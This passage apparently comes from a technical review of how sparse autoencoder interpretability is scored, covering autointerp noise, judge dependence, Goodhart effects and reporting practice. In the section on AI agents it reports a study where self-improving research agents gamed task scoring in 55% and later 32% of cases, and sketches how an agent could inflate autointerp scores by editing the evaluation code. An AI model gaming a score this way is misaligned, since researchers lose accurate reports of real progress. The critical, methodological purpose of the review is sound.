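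Gao and colleagues tried a measure that would reveal missing latents. They predict every latent's activation from its description, in this case a set of word patterns, feed the predictions through the decoder and back into the language model, and check how well the model still predicts text. They scale each predicted activation $s$ by $E[sa]/E[s^2]$ to fit the true activation $a$ as closely as possible. The result gets worse when a latent is dead, because it contributes nothing, and when a description predicts firings that don't occur, because they add errors.

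On GPT-2 small, larger and sparser SAEs also did better by this measure, so the rise in autointerp scores with width and sparsity is probably not all inflation.

### Gains that depend on one judge

In SAEBench, gpt4o-mini both writes the descriptions and judges them. A vague description such as "formal terms" may score well because the same model interprets it the same way both times, while a person or another model would interpret it differently. A design that happens to produce latents with such descriptions would score higher without being any clearer to anyone else.

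There is little evidence about the size of this effect. The correlations between GPT-5-mini's and GPT-5's scores in *C²R* suggest that scores carry over fairly well between related models from one company. They do not show whether an SAE selected with one judge would still score highest with another. Testing that would require selecting an SAE with one judge and scoring it with a judge from a different company.

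Selecting descriptions is riskier than selecting SAEs. Chanin's runs with fixed latents had a standard deviation of 0.002 in the average, which corresponds to 0.002 × √1000 ≈ 0.06 per latent. If a pipeline wrote five equally good descriptions for each latent and kept the highest-scoring one, each latent's score would rise by about 1.16 × 0.06 ≈ 0.07. Averaging over 1,000 latents would not remove this gain, because the selection raises the expected score of every latent. Scores cannot exceed 1, which would reduce the gain somewhat, but it could still be several times the threshold. Scoring the chosen descriptions again on new text would remove the part of the gain that came from luck.

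Replacing the judge does not necessarily give an independent check. *CE-Bench* (2025) scores SAEs by comparing their activations on contrasting texts, with a penalty for firing too many latents. It sets the size of the penalty by searching for the value that best matches the results of existing methods, and it refers to SAEBench's results as ground truth. When the two benchmarks agree about which design is more interpretable, part of that agreement comes from this tuning.

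### AI agents that improve SAEs

An AI agent can try a thousand designs, which a person rarely does. The clearest record of the results comes from synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the artificial activations that Chanin also used to test probing, TPP and SCR. It matches each latent to the true concept it most resembles and calculates the latent's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A latent that fires on 90% of its concept's occurrences, and is right in 86% of its firings, has an F1 of 0.88. That was the average for the best design tested, a Matryoshka SAE. Classifiers trained directly on each concept averaged 0.97.

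Chanin then left Claude Opus 4.6 running in a loop to improve the SAE. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote a report. By morning the F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97. The average cosine similarity between latents and true concepts rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin could reach only about 0.87 at this width, even with a perfect encoder.

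These gains are genuine within the synthetic data, because the score compares latents with the truth, but it is unclear whether they hold for a language model. Chanin suspects that Claude overfitted its design to one synthetic dataset, and the first tests on real SAEs were inconclusive. One of the main changes broke the SAE at its original strength, and at lower strength its effect could not be distinguished from noise. On SAEBench, TPP rose while SCR fell. Chanin estimated that testing one change properly, over several seeds and L0 values, would cost more than $1,000.

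That change also produced a small Goodhart effect, though not on the autointerp score. Claude had adapted a method from a 2010 paper in which the encoder makes a first estimate, then corrects it using what the reconstruction still lacks. With more than three rounds of correction, the SAE reconstructed the activations better but matched the true concepts less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen a similar pattern in the Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, any leftover will slightly resemble some unrelated latent. Using that latent lowers the error but adds a false firing.

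Other researchers warned Chanin that much of this kind of progress is noise. One had automated research on probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs through repeated search, and found that a large early gain came from fitting noise. The same researcher pointed to an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent's last "improvement" to a training program was a change of random seed. Chanin agreed that noise probably explained a good deal of the progress, but thought the method worthwhile if one idea in ten was sound.

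Sakana AI gave its research agents a similar task on real language models in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026). The agents had to improve SAE reconstruction at a fixed sparsity on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, without harming the model's behaviour or leaving latents unused. The entry that an AI reviewer rated highest cut reconstruction error by 29% to 54% compared with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but took about 40 times as long to train. It repeatedly corrected the encoder's estimate, using the same family of methods that made reconstruction scores misleading on the synthetic data. Its score on one test that perturbs targeted latents got worse, and Lange and colleagues say that the gains do not establish better interpretability. If the score that worsened was TPP, as its description suggests, the drop is weak evidence of harm, since TPP is unreliable.

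In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) have agents search a fixed SAE. Each of ten agents had to find the best latent for a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, among 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE. The agents wrote test sentences and saw which latents fired, but could not try steering before they submitted an answer. The best agent scored 92.9 for picking a latent that fires on the concept and not on similar text, compared with 98.9 for latents chosen by experts. The best steering score among the agents was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' latents. The agents did well at finding latents that fire selectively, which they could test, but poorly at finding latents that steer, which they could not. Part of the steering gap may exist because some of the experts' latents were already public examples of successful steering.

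None of these agents had the autointerp score as its target, and one that did might game it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its own code for eight days and tested the results on a separate set of tasks. The first version gamed the task's scoring in 55% of cases and the last in 32%. The decline is encouraging, particularly because the process did not aim for it, but 32% is still high. An agent with access to the autointerp code could add random sequences to each test, which raises the baseline score, or filter out the latents with low scores. Either change could raise the average without changing the SAE.

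### How much pressure the score is under

Developers train SAEs to reconstruct activations sparsely and check the autointerp score afterwards, so a defender of the score can argue that it is under too little optimization pressure for Goodhart's law to matter.

Published training methods largely support the premise. *C²R* penalises absorption, and Balagansky and colleagues change the reconstruction loss. Both use autointerp only as a check on the finished SAE, though Balagansky and colleagues do cite the result as a sign of their method's superiority. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) comes closer, because it adds a term to the loss of TopK SAEs for image models with the stated aim of making latents more interpretable:

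$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \lambda R$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ revives dead latents and $R$ is an extra sparsity penalty. A separate monosemanticity score measures interpretability after training, and no language model acts as a judge during training.

The score is impractical as a training loss. The judge's answers have no gradient, so gradient descent can't optimise them as it does the reconstruction error. An evaluation also takes about nine minutes, too long to repeat at each of the hundreds of thousands of training steps. Anyone who wants to optimise the score directly will probably do it by searching over autoencoder designs.

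The published results are consistent with nobody having optimized hard for autointerp scores. If developers had been selecting for them, newer architectures should have scored higher than older ones, but SAEBench found that scores hardly differ between architectures. The Matryoshka design is known for its results on other measures.

Even when developers do little to optimize the score directly, it can rise for the wrong reasons, because optimizing reconstruction and sparsity affects it indirectly. Absorption and splitting arise in ordinary training, and both produce narrow latents that are easy to describe. A developer who widens an SAE to improve reconstruction also raises its autointerp score, and may take the higher score as separate confirmation that the latents are better.

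The pressure could also increase quickly. At Karvonen's estimate of a dollar for six small SAEs, and a dollar or two for each evaluation, an agent could train and score 100 designs for $120 to $220. That is far less than the $1,000 Chanin estimates for testing a single change properly.

The closest thing so far to a test of direct optimisation concerns single latents. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* selected latents by autointerp score and then measured steering, which the score is supposed to predict. Keeping only the 10% of latents with the highest scores made steering worse on two language models and better on a third. The comparison was only between all latents and the top tenth, so it can't show whether a milder selection would have helped.

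## Choosing an autoencoder and reporting the score

Browsing an SAE's latents and steering a model with them may require different SAEs, so the choice should depend on the intended use. The autointerp score should count only if it measures something close to that use.

| Use | Closest measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing and labelling latents | Autointerp score, plus a sample of descriptions read by hand | The score barely reacts to cases that a latent misses |
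| Detecting a concept | *sae-probes* with k = 1, or a probe on the user's own labelled examples | An ordinary probe on the activation vector often does better |
| Removing knowledge | Accuracy on the target subject and on unrelated subjects after the edit | SAEBench tests one subject, and its noise is unknown |
| Steering | A steering test with the same concepts for every SAE | One SAE can take most of a day |

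*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* found that at matched L0 the autointerp score and steering put only 58% of SAE pairs in the same order. A developer who dropped the SAEs with low autointerp scores and steered only with the rest would therefore often discard the better SAE. Developers might still do this to save time, because the autointerp score is about as quick as *sae-probes*, which took Chanin 5 to 15 minutes per SAE once the language model's activations were stored. Steering with 25 concepts instead of 100 may be a better way to save time, since it takes about a quarter as long, though it doubles the noise.

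### Labels need reading

The autointerp score suits labelling better than any other use, but a good score doesn't guarantee good labels. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the descriptions that EleutherAI's software wrote for the first 50 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE and rejected 19 (38%). Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the text a latent fires on when the latent's effect on the output mattered more, two were wrong and three were hard to read.

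Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked interpretability researchers to describe 27 latents by hand, using test prompts and steering. On detection, the researchers' descriptions scored 58.0% and the software's 85.1%. For one latent, the software's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while the human description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the human descriptions are more accurate because they account for weak activations, which make up over 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strong ones, and that the judge then struggles to apply all the qualifications. This is plausible, but it depends on their view of what makes a description good. One human description scored 30.5%, so some may have been poor.

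Anyone who needs labels should read a few dozen descriptions from each candidate SAE alongside text that activates the latents, including text that activates them only weakly. This can expose an SAE with unusable labels, but it can't rank two similar ones. If about 38% of descriptions fail for both SAEs, the failure rates in samples of 50 from each can differ by up to 19 percentage points by chance.

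### Which SAEBench scores to report

Chanin sorts the audited scores into those to report by default and those to avoid. The ratio in the table is the signal-to-noise ratio on four very different SAEs.

| Score | Advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction measures | Report | 8–14 |
| *sae-probes* | Report | 5–7 |
| Original sparse probing | Report | 1.8–4.2 |
| RAVEL, overall score | Report | 2.6 |
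| Autointerp, 1,000 latents | Report | 1.8 |
| SCR | Avoid | 1.5–3.9 |
| TPP | Avoid | 1.1–3.9 |
| RAVEL, separate parts | Avoid | 0.7–1.0 |

The overall RAVEL score averages two parts, which measure whether an edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves other facts alone. On the Gemma Scope SAE of width 65,000, the noise from changing the random seed is almost 0.02 for each part but only 0.001 for their average. The errors in the two parts must nearly cancel, so a paper that highlights one part is highlighting mostly noise.

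Autointerp is on the default list even though it barely separates SAEs. Its ratio is lower than that of SCR with 20 or fewer latents switched off, a setting Chanin advises against. Autointerp still belongs on the list because its score is repeatable and rises steadily during training, whereas SCR can fall. Those properties justify reporting the score as a check for serious problems, but not using it to choose among good SAEs.

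The default list also has no test for unlearning or steering, two of the four uses, so a developer who follows it exactly will learn little about how well an SAE does either. Chanin did not audit unlearning, which needs a chat-tuned language model, whereas most SAE research uses base models. Chanin also treated steering benchmarks as out of scope.

### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a test to run before treating a score difference as evidence about architecture. It has three steps:

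1. Score the same latents several times, changing only one part of the pipeline. They suggest changing the random draw of example texts, because it costs least and often causes the most instability.
2. Calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC), which should be at least 0.5. Below that, most of the variance in scores comes from the pipeline and not from differences between latents.
3. Compare the top-scoring latents from each pair of runs. The lift, which is their overlap relative to random lists, should be at least 2. Near 1, choosing the best latents is a lottery.

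Comparing the wording of the descriptions from different runs would be cheaper, but the wording stays similar even when the scores change a lot.

None of their four scores passes the ICC threshold when the draw changes. They advise against comparing papers with different pipelines on a score that fails, or at least urge caution. Taken strictly, this advice would rule out all such comparisons on these four scores.

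The lift threshold is lenient because two top-ten lists can reach it while sharing fewer than one latent on average. Anyone choosing ten latents for close study should require far more overlap.

Both thresholds apply to single latents. A developer comparing two SAEs by average score should instead repeat the whole evaluation and check whether the gap between the averages exceeds the noise threshold.

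### The Minimum Reporting Checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues also list five things that every paper with autointerp scores should state:

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Name, size and type | It changed detection scores more than any other choice, and decides which latents can be tested at all |
| Sampling | Number of active examples and how the software chose them | Strong activations are easier to describe than weak ones |
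| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a warning if there was only one | A new draw reorders the latents |
| Explainer | Model name and version | Two explainers can give similar averages but disagree about which latents are clearest |
| Stability | ICC, lift or both | A stable average can hide unstable latents |

The choice of text affects which latents are tested, as does the number of active examples required. In one sample of latents from Pythia-160M, 258 fired at least once on the Pile and 215 on Wikipedia. Requiring exactly ten active examples removed 51% of the latents from Apertus-8B. Two papers can therefore report averages over quite different latents from the same SAE.

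The checklist leaves out the judge, because van der Ben and colleagues used the same one throughout. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows why a paper should name it too. This study compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs that use a bypass, intended to deal with the extremely large values that some activations contain. Two language models, Qwen and Mistral, took turns as explainer and judge. On Pythia-1.4B, the most important latents had these AUCs:

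| Explainer | Judge | Ordinary SAE | With bypass | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.551 | 0.732 | 0.181 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.669 | 0.743 | 0.074 |

The ordinary SAE's score changed by 0.118 when the two models swapped roles, and the apparent benefit of the bypass more than halved. The bypass still scored higher with both pairings on this model, which is better evidence than either pairing alone, although each condition covers only 100 latents from one SAE. The bypass lowered the scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The study also trained probes on 20 latents from each type of SAE, and their average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on all eight models. These probe results give no reason to prefer the bypass for detecting concepts.

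A paper should also state the number of latents scored, the share that are dead, the width, the L0 and the mix of active and inactive texts. Readers need the mix to work out the floor.

### What a judge scores without the description

A floor is worth publishing because a simple rule can outscore the language models used as judges. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, in which the judge decides whether marked tokens fit a description. The software had cut each active text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak was on the middle token in 91.3% of these texts. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

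Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. If the marks in inactive texts were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer reliably beat the language models. Chen also found no sign that the judges used the shortcut, though few test items could have revealed it.

SAEBench's autointerp test does not have this problem, because it shows the judge unmarked sequences. The equivalent rule for this test is to answer "None" every time. Chen recommends publishing the score of the best such rule beside the judge's score, and repeating the test with the descriptions shuffled among the latents. On text without the shortcut, one judge's simulation score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so that judge was clearly using the descriptions. Any developer can add the shuffled control with about one extra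 judging run.

### Tests without a written description

A low autointerp score can come from a poor description of a clear latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove the description from the test. Their main method, intruder detection, works as follows:

1. Pick one tenth of the latent's activation range, such as the weakest tenth, and draw four texts of 32 tokens on which the latent fires at that strength.
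2. Add an intruder, a text on which other latents fire but this one does not.
3. Mark the active tokens in the four texts, and about the same number of random tokens in the intruder.
4. Ask a language model which of the five texts is the intruder. Guessing gives 20%.

Repeating this over all ten strengths gives the latent's score. For the bridge latent, the judge might see texts about a viaduct, a footbridge, a drawbridge and a railway crossing next to one about a dentist. It could find the intruder without deciding whether "bridges" covers viaducts. Weak firings count as much as strong ones, unlike in SAEBench.

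Paulo and Belrose did the intruder detection task themselves for 56 latents and were right 65% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.50 for detection scores. This favours intruder detection, but the comparison is biased towards it because the humans did only that task. The uncertainty is also large with 56 latents, with a range of roughly 0.76 to 0.91 for the 0.85 correlation and 0.27 to 0.67 for the 0.50 correlation. All the latents came from TopK SAEs on one very small language model.

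Intruder detection still depends on the judge. Llama 3.1 8B got only 27%, barely above guessing. Random marks may also look odd in any text, which could make the intruder easier to spot. The method uses only the encoder and, like the autointerp score, rarely tests the cases a latent misses. It also produces no label, so searching an SAE's latents still requires descriptions.

Paulo and Belrose tried a version that takes less compute, using a small text-embedding model to check whether the texts that activate a latent resemble each other. Its scores were close to chance except for the strongest activations.

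*CE-Bench* does without a judge altogether. Its developers had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, such as one about a powerful computer and one about a useless device. For each pair, they average every latent's activation over each story, which gives two lists, $V_1$ and $V_2$. With $\bar{V}$ for the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all pairs and $S$ for the SAE's sparsity, measured so that more active latents give a higher value, the score is

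$$\max|V_1 - V_2| + \max|V_1 + V_2 - \bar{V}| - 0.25\,S$$

The same SAE gets the same score regardless of the random seed used for scoring. But each maximum comes from a single latent, so an SAE could have thousands of hard-to-interpret latents without getting a lower score.

CE-Bench's developers tuned its sparsity penalty to match SAEBench. On 48 SAEs, the penalty raised the share of SAE pairs that the two benchmarks rank the same way from 70% to 77%, and the rank correlation from 0.55 to 0.71. Because autointerp scores tend to fall as L0 rises, subtracting a sparsity term would improve the match even if it added no information about the latents. The developers suggest using CE-Bench as a light filter during development and several metrics for a final evaluation, which seems right.

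Output-based tests cover what these methods leave out. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the latents they examined are better described by their effect on the model's output. For one of these, a researcher's description that the latent predicts a next word related to applications scored 55% on detection, while the software's description of its inputs scored 85.5%. Detection therefore gives a lower score to the description that would help someone steer. The output score of Arad and colleagues can screen such latents with little compute, but only a full steering test shows whether the resulting text is good.

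### Leaving the score out

Some developers now omit the autointerp score. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, introduce an SAE that keeps the k activations furthest from zero, positive or negative, so one latent can represent "man" when positive and "woman" when negative. They skip the autointerp test because others have questioned its reliability, citing Heap and colleagues' work on random language models. The test would also fit their design poorly, since a latent with two opposite meanings needs two descriptions.

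The AbsTopK paper omits the automated interpretability score and reports the other SAEBench tasks: unlearning, absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. It singles out SCR as especially favourable to AbsTopK, but SCR and TPP are the two tests that Chanin later advised against. Results on the remaining four are mixed. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, for example, AbsTopK scores higher than TopK on RAVEL (0.85 against 0.76) but lower on sparse probing (0.81 against 0.84). Dropping an unreliable score is defensible, but the abstract still says that AbsTopK "enhances interpretability", and none of the reported tests measures whether a person can understand a typical latent.

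### Choosing between three SAEs

Suppose a developer has three SAEs of width 65,000 for the same layer of the same model. The made-up scores below come from one run each of SAEBench's autointerp test, *sae-probes* with k = 1, and a steering test that uses the same 100 concepts for every SAE.

| SAE | L0 | Autointerp | Probing | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.862 | 0.752 | 0.14 |
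| B | 80 | 0.851 | 0.765 | 0.15 |
| C | 80 | 0.828 | 0.763 | 0.22 |
| Gap needed | – | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.047 |

The gaps needed for autointerp and probing are Chanin's thresholds for single runs. For steering, the developer ran the test five times on SAE B and multiplied the standard deviation, 0.012, by 3.93.

For labelling, the choice is between A and B. Both beat C by more than 0.016, but the 0.011 gap between them is too small to decide which is better. More runs per SAE might show which scores higher, but the better one would give only one fewer wrong answer for every six or seven latents. Reading 50 descriptions from each SAE is a better use of the time.

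B and C detect concepts about equally well, differing by only 0.002, and both clearly beat A. B is the best choice for someone who wants to label latents and also use them as detectors.

On steering, A and B are tied and C scores at least 0.07 higher, although C has the lowest autointerp score. A developer who had filtered by autointerp score would have discarded the best SAE for steering.

Averaging the three rankings would put B first at 1.7, ahead of C at 2 and A at 2.3. That average is a poor guide for someone who only wants to steer. None of the columns measures knowledge removal, so a user who wants that would have to test it separately.

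The table also doesn't show which architecture is best. A has half the L0 of the other two, and a lower L0 tends to raise autointerp scores. Each SAE comes from one training run. The developer can use the table to choose among these three SAEs, but not to claim that A's design produces clearer latents than C's.

### Questions for a paper that claims better interpretability

- Did the authors compare the designs at the same width and over a range of L0 values, with baselines trained as carefully as the new design?
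- How many latents did they score, and how many times did they train each SAE?
- What would a judge score without the description, or with another latent's description?
- Who was the judge, and does the ranking survive a change of judge? *C²R* reports that its judge agreed with people 97.3% of the time but that the correlation was 0.74. Agreement can look very high when most of the answers are "no", so the correlation is the figure to look at.
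- How many designs and settings did the authors try, and did they score the winner again with a new seed?
- Did an SAE with a partly random encoder or decoder score clearly worse?
- Does any of the evidence depend on the decoder? If not, the paper says nothing about steering or removing knowledge.
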